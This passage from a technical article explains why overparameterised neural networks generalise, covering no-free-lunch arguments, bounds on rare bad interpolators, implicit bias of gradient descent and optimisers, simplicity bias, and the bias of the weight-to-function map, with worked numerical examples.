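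The same holds for any finite set of inputs and two classes. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of each unseen input is a fair coin flip, independent of the training set. Every learner, including one that always answers "tasty", then averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs. This is the *no-free-lunch* theorem. A learner that does better than chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others, so high accuracy on unseen inputs always reflects a match between the rule and the learner. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for expected performance in terms of how well the learner's assumptions match the rules that actually occur.

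Researchers disagree about whether it also follows that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it does not, because treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a quantitative reason in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. There are few short programs, so at most about 1 in 500 strings of labels can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over labellings with no pattern.

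Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained fully connected networks on tabular data and used compressed versions of the networks to encode the labels. On most of the data sets, this took far less space than listing the labels one by one. They argue that real problems tend to follow simple rules, and that networks tend to learn simple rules even on data they were not designed for.

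However, a network may not favour a rule just because the rule has a short description. In the parity rule, for example, the label is the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1. The rule fits on one line, and there is no noise or class overlap. But changing any single input flips the label, so the ten examples most similar to a given one all have the opposite label. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained a network on this rule in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*. It reached 100% training accuracy and 38% test accuracy. A learner that gives similar inputs similar labels would be expected to score below one half. Much longer training can sometimes lead to good test accuracy on parity, as *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) describes.

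A shared pattern that suits the learner helps it generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, train the same six-weight linear model on two toy data sets of four examples each. Every example has one private input, which is non-zero for that example alone. In the "real" set, a sixth input also matches the label in all the examples, while in the "random" set the sixth input is always zero. Gradient descent from zero fits both sets exactly. On the real set, it ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each training example's private input, so the model classifies a held-out fifth example correctly. On the random set, the model's output for the fifth example is exactly 0, so it makes no prediction.

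In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the match varies between kinds of data. They replaced the ReLU inside a network's units with a function tuned to each data set. On image classification this brought almost no gain, and tuning that started from the ReLU ended close to it. On 16 tabular data sets, plain networks were generally less accurate than boosted trees, and the tuned functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more abrupt changes. Tabular data often need such changes because a different day of the week can change an outcome completely, whereas a slightly altered photograph usually shows the same object. The plain ReLU network still suited some of the tables well.

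### When bad interpolators become rare

A training set can also be large enough to rule out nearly all poor solutions, whatever the size of the network. *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes* (Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz, 2024) derives this result for classes that do not overlap. The paper assumes that the learner can represent a finite number of classifiers, that some of these are perfect, and that training is equally likely to end at any classifier with zero training error.

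A classifier with true error E fits n random training examples with probability (1 − E)ⁿ. Perfect classifiers always survive this test. Those with a true error of at least ε survive with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the average share of bad classifiers among the interpolators is at most

R · (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ R · e^(−εn),

where R is the number of imperfect classifiers divided by the number of perfect ones. The VC bound is a guarantee that no bad interpolator exists. Martinetz and colleagues ask only that bad ones be rare, which takes far fewer examples. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and a larger network does worse only if its extra weights raise R.

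One test of the bound used points in a circle, with two classes on either side of a narrow gap and a straight line through the centre as the classifier. About 1 direction in 100 separates the classes perfectly, and R was put at 98. To ensure that at most a quarter of interpolators have a true error above 10%, the VC bound requires 363 training examples and the new bound 60, while 8 were enough in practice. With a 65-weight polynomial classifier, the VC bound rose to 8,592 examples, but 16 were enough. Near-perfect accuracy requires more data. Even for the straight-line classifier on this easy problem, the new bound requires about 920 examples to ensure that at most 1% of interpolators have an error of 1% or more.

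The bound now depends on the difficulty of the problem only through R, and nobody knows R for real networks and data sets. If a learner gives equal weight to every labelling of N inputs, R is about 2ᴺ. The bound then becomes useful for ε = 0.1 only when n exceeds about 7N, which is more examples than there are inputs. This is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. The analysis therefore explains why the number of weights need not matter, but it assumes that good classifiers are reasonably common.

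The assumption that all interpolators are equally likely is also an idealisation. Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, accept that gradient descent does not choose evenly among them, but argue that it would need an exponentially strong preference for bad solutions to keep finding them once they are so rare. This defence is reasonable for large training sets but weaker for the small ones they could test. They drew random interpolators for two Gaussian classes in ten dimensions with D = 4, and with 30 training examples about 75% of them had a test accuracy above 80%. That is good for so little data, but the best possible accuracy on this problem is 97.7%.

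Martinetz and colleagues extended the theory to over-parameterised networks without assuming that a perfect classifier exists, using an approximation and a guess at how true error is distributed over all the classifiers. In the resulting learning curve, error falls from chance level towards a floor, and the excess over the floor halves after η examples, where η is a fitted constant. For an image network with 11.2 million weights, η was 65 on MNIST with a floor of 0.35%, and 4,000 on CIFAR-10 with a floor of 9.5%. The curves fitted well, though less well with few examples. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the fitted floor was about 36%, which seems too high to be the lowest error such a network can represent. It more likely reflects which solutions training reaches.

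### Three baselines to run first

Almost any method can score near-perfectly on easy data, so a network's accuracy means little until it is compared with that of simpler classifiers on the same split. Three of these classifiers take minutes to run.

A majority-class classifier always predicts the most common label. If 95% of the mangoes in a dataset are good, it scores 95%, so a network that scores 96% has learned very little. A linear classifier separates classes with a straight boundary. If it matches the network's accuracy, a nearly straight boundary is enough to separate the classes, as with round Gaussian classes, and the network's ability to draw complicated boundaries made no visible difference.

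The nearest-neighbour classifier tests separation and coverage together. When it matches the network's accuracy, similar examples have the same label and the training set is dense enough, as in the 64-cell example. It needs features on comparable scales, since a column measured in thousands would otherwise dominate every distance, and it is less accurate when training labels are wrong. Its held-out error also gives a rough upper estimate of the Bayes error, and *ProbabilityBench* uses it for this purpose.

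If the network clearly beats all three baselines, its inductive bias probably suits the rule better than theirs. On monks-2, for example, the network of Olson and colleagues beat both the majority class and a random forest by more than 25 points. A strong non-linear method such as a forest or boosted trees is a sensible fourth baseline because it can show whether the advantage is specific to neural networks.

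The gap between the network and the nearest-neighbour rule must also be larger than chance would produce. Suppose the network gets 40 of 40 test mangoes right and the nearest-neighbour rule gets 38. The two methods disagree on only two mangoes, and if they were equally good, the same method would be right about both half of the time.

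## What gradient descent adds

Martinetz and colleagues treated every classifier with zero training error as an equally likely result of training. Gradient descent is more likely to reach some of these classifiers than others, depending on the loss, the size of the starting weights, the optimiser and when training stops. On small data sets, these factors can determine whether training produces an interpolator that generalises well.

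### Why training continues after the last error

For a two-class problem, a network outputs one number, whose sign gives the predicted class. Let m be this output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so m is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss of the example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, and it never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every m and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing.

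Scaling up all the weights equally doesn't change the predictions, because only the sign of the output counts. Predictions can change if the weights grow at different rates, because the weight vector then changes direction. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight vector is ŵ · ln t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set, where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) is at least 1 on every example.

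This happens because, in the tail of the loss, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). An example with m = 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary outweigh all the others, and they alone determine how the direction of the weights changes.

A problem with two weights and two examples illustrates the process. Multiplying each input by its label gives the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the classifier is correct on an example when m, the weighted sum at that point, is positive. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and the loss is e^(−m), which is almost identical to the logistic loss when m is large. Both examples then have m = 0 and count equally, so the first step points along (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1) and already classifies both correctly. But the limiting direction is that of the shortest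 vector with 2w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, which is (½, 1), so the weights turn towards (1, 2) as training continues.

With very small steps, the weights at time t are w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t):

| Time t | Training loss | w₂ / w₁ | Distance from the boundary to the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
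| 1,000,000 | 0.0000013 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

The margin nearly doubles, and most of the gain comes early. Training from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 cuts the loss a thousandfold but adds only 0.02 to the margin. In general, the loss falls like 1/t while the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent does not lead to the maximum-margin separator when the tail of the loss falls off like a power of the margin m, much more slowly than an exponential. For losses that do lead there, convergence is slow partly because the step size is fixed, and steps that make up for the shrinking gradient can make it much faster.

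Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They presented this as a sign that the margin may keep improving. This is only weak evidence, because the held-out error was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images, so at most 0.2 points of the improvement came later.

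The same run helps explain the rising test loss that Bornschein and colleagues saw on small image sets. Held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while held-out error fell. A misclassified image has negative m, and m becomes more negative as the weights grow, so the image's loss rises like log t even if no prediction changes.

A large margin is useful because standard bounds give tighter guarantees for classifiers with larger margins, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) added the condition that the data have low noise, which informally means a clear gap between the classes. The margin matters more when there are few examples. If there are 2,000 mangoes and a wide gap between good and bad, almost any simple boundary that fits them runs through the gap, but with only ten, a boundary halfway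 between the nearest good and bad mangoes is safer than one right beside a mango.

### Margins in networks with several layers

In many networks, as in linear models, scaling up the weights scales up the output, and this is what makes the weights grow. In a ReLU network with L layers and no added constants, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, so doubling the weights of a two-layer network quadruples its output. Such networks are called homogeneous. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) defines the normalised margin of such a network as the smallest margin m in the training set divided by the L-th power of the weight norm, so that scaling up the weights does not change it.

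"Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks" proves that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and its difference from the exact normalised margin shrinks to zero. The loss tends to zero, and the weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), where L is the network's order of homogeneity. Any limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the problem of maximising the normalised margin. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

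Every optimum satisfies the first-order conditions, but a stationary point can satisfy them without being optimal, just as the ground is level at a mountain pass as well as at a hilltop. For linear classifiers, only the separator with the largest margin satisfies these conditions, whereas in a deep network a solution with a poor margin can also satisfy them.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow reaches the maximum margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks, it may end at a point that is not even a local optimum of the margin, and for some training sets this happens with positive probability from random starting weights. In their counterexample, the weights of one hidden unit grow without limit while those of the other stay fixed.

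In one such case, two examples of the same class lie at (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and the network has two hidden units, one initially pointing straight up and the other straight down. The downward unit's weighted sum is negative for both examples, so it outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The upward unit has to fit both examples alone, which gives a normalised margin of 0.125 in the limit. Two units, each aimed at one example, would reach about 0.26.

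On MNIST, Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size, and the normalised margin rose to about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which their theorem does not cover. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the stationary-point result to networks that are not exactly homogeneous. Together, these results show that the margin tends to grow after interpolation, but slowly and with no guarantee of reaching the maximum.

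### Small starting weights and low-rank solutions

The size of the starting weights can have a larger effect, and it acts before the network fits the data. Linear networks with several layers show why. They multiply their weight matrices together, so they can compute only what a single matrix can. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one input direction to one combination of outputs. A pattern's strength is its singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength.

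*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora et al., 2019) shows that gradient descent changes a singular value at a speed proportional to its current size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, where N is the number of layers. With one layer the power is 0, so size makes no difference. With two layers the power is 1, and with three it is 4/3, so large singular values grow faster than small ones.

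Suppose that two patterns start at strength 0.001 and that the data pull twice as hard on the first. If the pull stays constant, when the first pattern reaches strength 1, the second has reached 0.5 in a one-layer model, 0.03 in a two-layer model and 0.006 in a three-layer model. If both patterns instead started at 0.5 in the two-layer model, the second would reach 0.71. Small starting weights and extra layers thus help the network learn the patterns one at a time. Training passes through solutions of rank 1, then rank 2 and so on, and it can stop when one of them fits the data.

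To test this, Arora and colleagues trained such networks to fill in missing entries of a 100 × 100 table of rank 5 or 10. With few known entries, networks of three or four layers were much more accurate than networks of two, and with many known entries every depth did well. When few entries were known, the networks found tables with a lower effective rank but a larger sum of singular values than the minimum possible, contradicting an earlier conjecture that they minimise this sum. Arora and colleagues concluded that this implicit bias may not be equivalent to any simple penalty on the weights.

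A similar effect can select features. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, the weight on each input is a product of two trained numbers. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes how tiny starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and very large ones to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If the only training condition is 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, tiny starting weights lead to (1, 0), which ignores the second input, and very large ones lead to (0.8, 0.4), which uses both. When only a few inputs matter, the solution from tiny starting weights is usually better.

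Large starting weights produce the lazy or kernel regime, in which the hidden layers' features barely change during training. Suppose an output is the product of two weights. If both are 10, raising the output by 1 takes a change of only 0.5% in each. If both are 0.01, each has to grow a hundredfold. With large weights, the network therefore behaves almost like a linear model built on its random starting features. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the initialisation scale controls the transition between this regime and the "rich" one, in which features change a great deal. They proved this for simple linear networks and observed the same transition in non-linear ones.

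### A task where the scale decides the result

Johan Wind's blog post *Implicit bias by small initialization* contains a small classification task that isolates this effect. Each example has ten independent, normally distributed inputs. The first two define a point in the plane, and the class is whichever of ten equal slices around the centre contains that point. The other eight inputs don't affect the class. There are 100 training examples, no label noise and no explicit regularisation. All the models are linear, and each trains by gradient descent until the average loss is at most 0.01, by which point it fits the training set perfectly.

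| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One layer | 53% |
| Two layers, standard starting weights | 60.3% |
| Three layers, output multiplied by 1,000 | 57.5% |
| Three layers, output divided by 10,000 | about 84% |
| Two layers that allow only rank 2 | 85% |

Every model without the rank limit can represent the same classifiers, so the differences between them come from training. The ideal classifier has rank 2 because it uses only two inputs. Dividing the output by 10,000 makes the starting matrix tiny, and Wind saw its singular values rise one at a time. After the second rose, the model fitted the training examples and training stopped, with the remaining singular values still near 0.0001. Multiplying the output by 1,000 removed most of this bias towards low rank and brought accuracy back to nearly the one-layer level.

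Standard starting weights fell in between because their size matters only relative to the final weights. In the ordinary three-layer model, the singular values ended up around 100, so starting values around 1 were already fairly small.

These results are compatible with those of Soudry and colleagues, whose limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights. Their theorem describes a single-layer linear model in the limit of infinite training, whereas Wind's models have several layers and stop training at a loss of 0.01. The logarithmic rate of convergence also means that the starting weights can affect the model for a very long time.

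Wind used a single draw of the data and 100 test examples. The quoted margins of error, such as 0.6 points for the two-layer model, reflect only the variation between ten runs with different starting weights. The sampling error from 100 test examples is four or five points, so the 84% and 85% models can't be ranked, and the step from 53% to 60.3% is uncertain. The gap between 57.5% and 84% is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples, although a second data draw would be a useful check. Even with the right rank imposed, the model got 15% of the test examples wrong on noise-free data. About ten training examples per slice are too few to place the borders precisely.

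With small starting weights, however, accuracy can rise early in training, collapse and recover much later. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) observed this in linear networks, in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, for both training and test accuracy. For one synthetic task, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to 0, then returns to 100% and stays there.

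Accuracy collapses because of the same one-at-a-time growth. Early on, all the patterns are tiny but present in useful proportions, so the largest output often belongs to the right class even though the loss has barely moved. Then the strongest pattern outgrows the rest, and the classifier becomes nearly rank 1. A rank-1 linear classifier gives each class a fixed multiple of a single number, so the highest score always goes to the class with either the largest or the smallest multiple. With ten equally common classes, it cannot get more than about 20% right. Accuracy recovers as further patterns grow, so anyone who uses very small starting weights risks stopping training before the recovery. The one-layer linear model on MNIST showed no dip.

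### Smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones

Training in the lazy regime also reduces some errors faster than others. Gusev and colleagues show that, with squared loss, the outputs on the training examples change at a rate equal to a matrix K times the remaining errors. If K hardly changes, the errors split into separate patterns, and each pattern shrinks like e^(−λt) with its own constant λ. If one pattern has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01, then at t = 5 less than 1% of the first pattern's error remains, compared with 95% of the second's. The second pattern takes a hundred times as long to shrink by the same proportion.

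For common architectures, the patterns with large λ tend to be simple, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. *SimBa* (2024) similarly cites Fourier analyses in which networks favour low-frequency patterns, which change gradually as the input changes. In the mango market, a network would quickly learn that softer mangoes are better, but would take much longer to learn that quality alternates between narrow bands of colour.

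This ordering helps when the true rule is smooth, and is one reason networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. It hurts on rules like parity, where good test accuracy may come only long after the network has fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking.

Gradient descent is only partly responsible for the ordering. The architecture and starting weights determine the matrix K, so training amplifies a bias that was already there. Comparisons with random interpolators also suggest this.

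### Step size and batch size

Soudry and colleagues assumed steps small enough for the loss to converge smoothly. In practice, people often use larger steps that make the loss oscillate as it falls, a condition known as the edge of stability. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that for logistic regression on separable data, large constant steps still lead to the maximum-margin direction, at the same 1/log t rate.

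Batch size affects training through noise, because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient from the full training set. The evidence does not show that this noise is necessary for good generalisation. An old argument, repeated in *SimBa*, holds that noise keeps training away from "sharp" minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and that solutions in flatter regions generalise better. But Arora and colleagues point to experiments in which training with almost no noise also generalised, and their theory of low-rank learning does not need noise. Poggio and colleagues reported that on easy problems, in which they included CIFAR, full-batch gradient descent can replace the stochastic version without affecting the results, given enough computing time.

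They also ran an experiment that helps explain why the starting weights matter so much. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, with no augmentation or regularisation, until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 epochs. Then, every 100 epochs, they added random noise to every layer and let training continue. The noise had a quarter of the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The training loss returned to its old level each time, but the weight norm and the test loss grew with each round.

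Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the training loss. If two weights fit the training data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, gradient descent from (3, −3) adds 1 to each weight and stops at (4, −2). This fits as well as (1, 1), the solution reached from (0, 0), but it still contains the starting weights (3, −3), which have no effect on the fit. Small starting weights are useful partly because they leave less of this irrelevant part in the solution. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found a similar rule in networks whose units square their inputs. Among a continuous family of solutions with zero loss, training consistently reached the one closest to the random start.

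How far this picture holds for ReLU networks depends on the data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied regression with one or two ReLU units. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution, though not exactly on it. Earlier work had found no such rule for arbitrary data, giving a counterexample with only three examples of three features each. The positive result does not cover small tasks with few features, so a good score on such a task needs another explanation.

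### Measuring implicit bias

Most of these results concern models simple enough to analyse by hand. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, proposed a way to measure the bias in other networks. They assume that the trained weights minimise the training loss plus some unknown penalty, so the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel at those weights. The gradient of the loss is easy to calculate, so one can choose a family of penalties and find the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

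Rudoler and colleagues' method recovered penalties that they had built in, and the known equivalence between early stopping and a penalty on squared weights. They also used it to estimate how strongly dropout penalises squared weights in deep networks. A good fit does not prove that the penalty is the right one, and the method can find only the kinds of penalty that the researchers include. It is also less informative for a network trained until the loss is almost flat, because little gradient remains to match. In that case, they can instead measure how far each training step departs from the full-batch gradient.

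### Other optimisers find other solutions

In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and small batches did not change the limiting direction. Adam reached zero training error on the same kind of data, but with a different separator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) finds that Adam and Muon also tend towards large margins, but with the size of the weights measured differently. Olson and colleagues used Adam for their 116 tables, so the theory of plain gradient descent does not directly explain their scores.

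Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training large language models, departs further. It makes all the non-zero singular values of each layer's update matrix roughly equal, which removes the advantage of strong patterns over weak ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon on a task that rewards finding shared structure. A small network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed output vectors. Each number could be presented in any of seven encodings, and the network could be asked to answer on any of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel.

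Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The one trained by stochastic gradient descent also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the rank of the underlying task. The one trained with simplified Muon had memorised each pairing separately and failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a much higher rank.

Gradient descent is not always the better choice. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compared it with simplified Muon on matrix-shaped inputs with a large share of wrong training labels. Each input contained a signal common to its class and a "shortcut", a feature specific to that example that could be used to memorise its label. In a simulation with 100 examples and 45% wrong labels, both methods fitted all the labels after the first step. Simplified Muon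 classified clean test examples almost perfectly when the shortcuts shared a direction, while gradient descent was close to chance. Gradient descent was clearly better when the shortcuts pointed in many directions.

Stopping time also affects which solution training reaches, even after the model has fitted the training set. Braun and colleagues proved that one step of simplified Muon can already fit the wrong labels and generalise well, while further training can lead to a much worse classifier.

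### When the easiest feature is the wrong one

A preference for simple patterns helps only when the simple pattern is the right one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature alone. Scrambling the complex features did not change their performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. This held for several architectures and optimisers, on both synthetic and image data.

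Dragutinović and colleagues demonstrated the conflict by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that indicated the digit. A network could then learn the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. They measured which feature it used by testing it on images where the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one shown.

At the pixel's original brightness, the network trained by stochastic gradient descent relied on the handwriting for longer than the one trained with Muon, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was made brighter, Muon did better. The pixel had become the dominant feature, so gradient descent learned it first, while Muon learned both features at once.

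An ordinary test set does not reveal this kind of failure. If every test image also contains the pixel, a network that ignores the handwriting can score close to 100%. That score is accurate for images from the same source, and the network fails only when the pixel is missing or misplaced. A medical scanner that leaves a mark on its images can cause the same problem if it belongs to a hospital that treats most of the patients with the disease. Removing a suspicious column, or shuffling its values in the test set, is an easy way to check whether a near-perfect score depends on it.

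## What the architecture contributes

A network's architecture makes some classifiers much more likely than others before training begins. Many settings of the weights can produce the same classifier, and usually far more settings produce a simple classifier than a complicated one. So if a simple classifier fits the training data, even an unbiased search over the weights is likely to find it. Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent also contributes to generalisation.

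### From weights to functions

The *weight-to-function map* links each setting of the weights to the classifier that the network computes with it. For a single unit, one can work out the map by hand. Suppose the shopper records only whether a mango is soft and whether it is brown, each as 1 or 0. The unit answers "good" when w₁ × soft + w₂ × brown + b is above zero. There are four kinds of mango, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, five of the rules have these probabilities:

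| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Every mango is good | 27.7% |
| Every mango is bad | 27.7% |
| Soft mangoes are good | 4.8% |
| Only mangoes that are both soft and brown are good | 1.5% |
| Mangoes that are either soft or brown, but not both, are good | 0% |

The two constant rules have a combined probability of more than 50%, compared with 12.5% if all 16 rules were equally likely. A single unit cannot represent the last rule, which requires a network with a hidden layer.

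In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the map from parameters to functions for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The network has 2,001 parameters. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

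One experiment sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, though if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common has a probability of about 1%, and by extrapolation the rarest are about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

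To see which functions were common, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, listing its outputs for the 128 inputs in a fixed order. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so they estimated it with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that build up the string, much as file compression does. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a string of coin flips scores high. Every high-probability function had low complexity. They found the same pattern when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how readily the output changes when an input changes.

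A result from algorithmic information theory had led them to expect this. For a broad class of maps from random inputs to outputs, the probability P(f) of an output f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. The same formula describes how RNA sequences map to folded shapes. It is only an upper limit, so it allows a simple function to be rare, and it does not prove that a given map favours anything. The evidence that neural networks have a strong bias comes from the sampling.

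There are too many possible functions on photographs for sampling to cover, so the evidence for larger networks is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random parameter settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the probability of each labelling by treating the network as infinitely wide, which makes the calculation manageable. In the more probable labellings, fewer images lay close to a decision boundary.

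### Weakening the preference for simple functions

These experiments show that random networks tend to compute simple functions, but they do not show that this bias is why trained networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the bias and seeing whether accuracy changes too. This is difficult with ReLU networks because their bias hardly depends on the spread of the random weights.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a different unit, the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. They varied σ, which sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8. When σ is large, a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer, so similar inputs often produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this regime chaotic, and the preference for simple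 functions is weaker there.

Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for target functions of different complexity. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training inputs, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half the test inputs right on average. On simple targets the network with σ = 1 did much better than the one with σ = 8, but on very complex targets both did badly. The network with σ = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the one with σ = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

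Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This preference was still too weak to outweigh the number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose a function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). There are about 2ᴷ of them, so their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, all levels of complexity are equally likely. If α = 0.9, complexity 100 is about a thousand times as likely as complexity 0. When Mingard and colleagues sampled random networks, the levels of complexity were almost equally likely at σ = 1, while at σ = 8 nearly all the probability lay with complex functions.

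Mingard and colleagues also compared this preference for simple functions with an outright ban on complex ones. They trained on 100 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, error rose steadily for the learner that picks functions at random, but barely changed for the network with σ = 1 once the limit was high enough to admit the target. A strong enough preference for simple functions therefore limits error much as a small model class would, even though the network can still express almost every function.

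The complexity of the functions that training finds can also be predicted without simulating training. For each level of complexity, the prediction is the share of random networks at that level multiplied by (1 − E)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error E fits m random training examples. The result closely followed the complexities that trained networks reached, for several targets and training-set sizes. σ also sets the size of the starting weights, which affects gradient descent directly. Because the prediction involves no gradient descent, its success suggests that the weight-to-function map accounts for most of the difference on this task.

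The same trend appeared on images, though the evidence is weaker. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had higher errors with larger σ and with more layers. Both changes push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions for these networks, so they could not repeat the prediction.

### How many examples a likely target needs

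Researchers call the repeated drawing that produces random interpolators *guess and check*. It has a simple mathematical analysis. Let p be the probability that random weights produce the target, meaning the rule that assigned the labels. A draw hits the target about once in 1/p attempts, and the target always passes the check, so guess and check usually stops within about 1/p attempts. A network with a true error of at least ε fits n training examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p attempts is both this bad and passes is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

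n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose about one random network in a million computes the target, so p = 2⁻²⁰. For a true error below 1% with a failure probability of 5%, n is (13.9 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,700 examples. If p is 2⁻⁴⁰, a million times smaller, n rises only to about 3,100.

This is essentially the bound of Martinetz and colleagues with 1/p in place of R, so the number of weights again matters only if it changes p. Good classifiers might be as common as that bound requires because of the weight-to-function map, at least when the target is simple.

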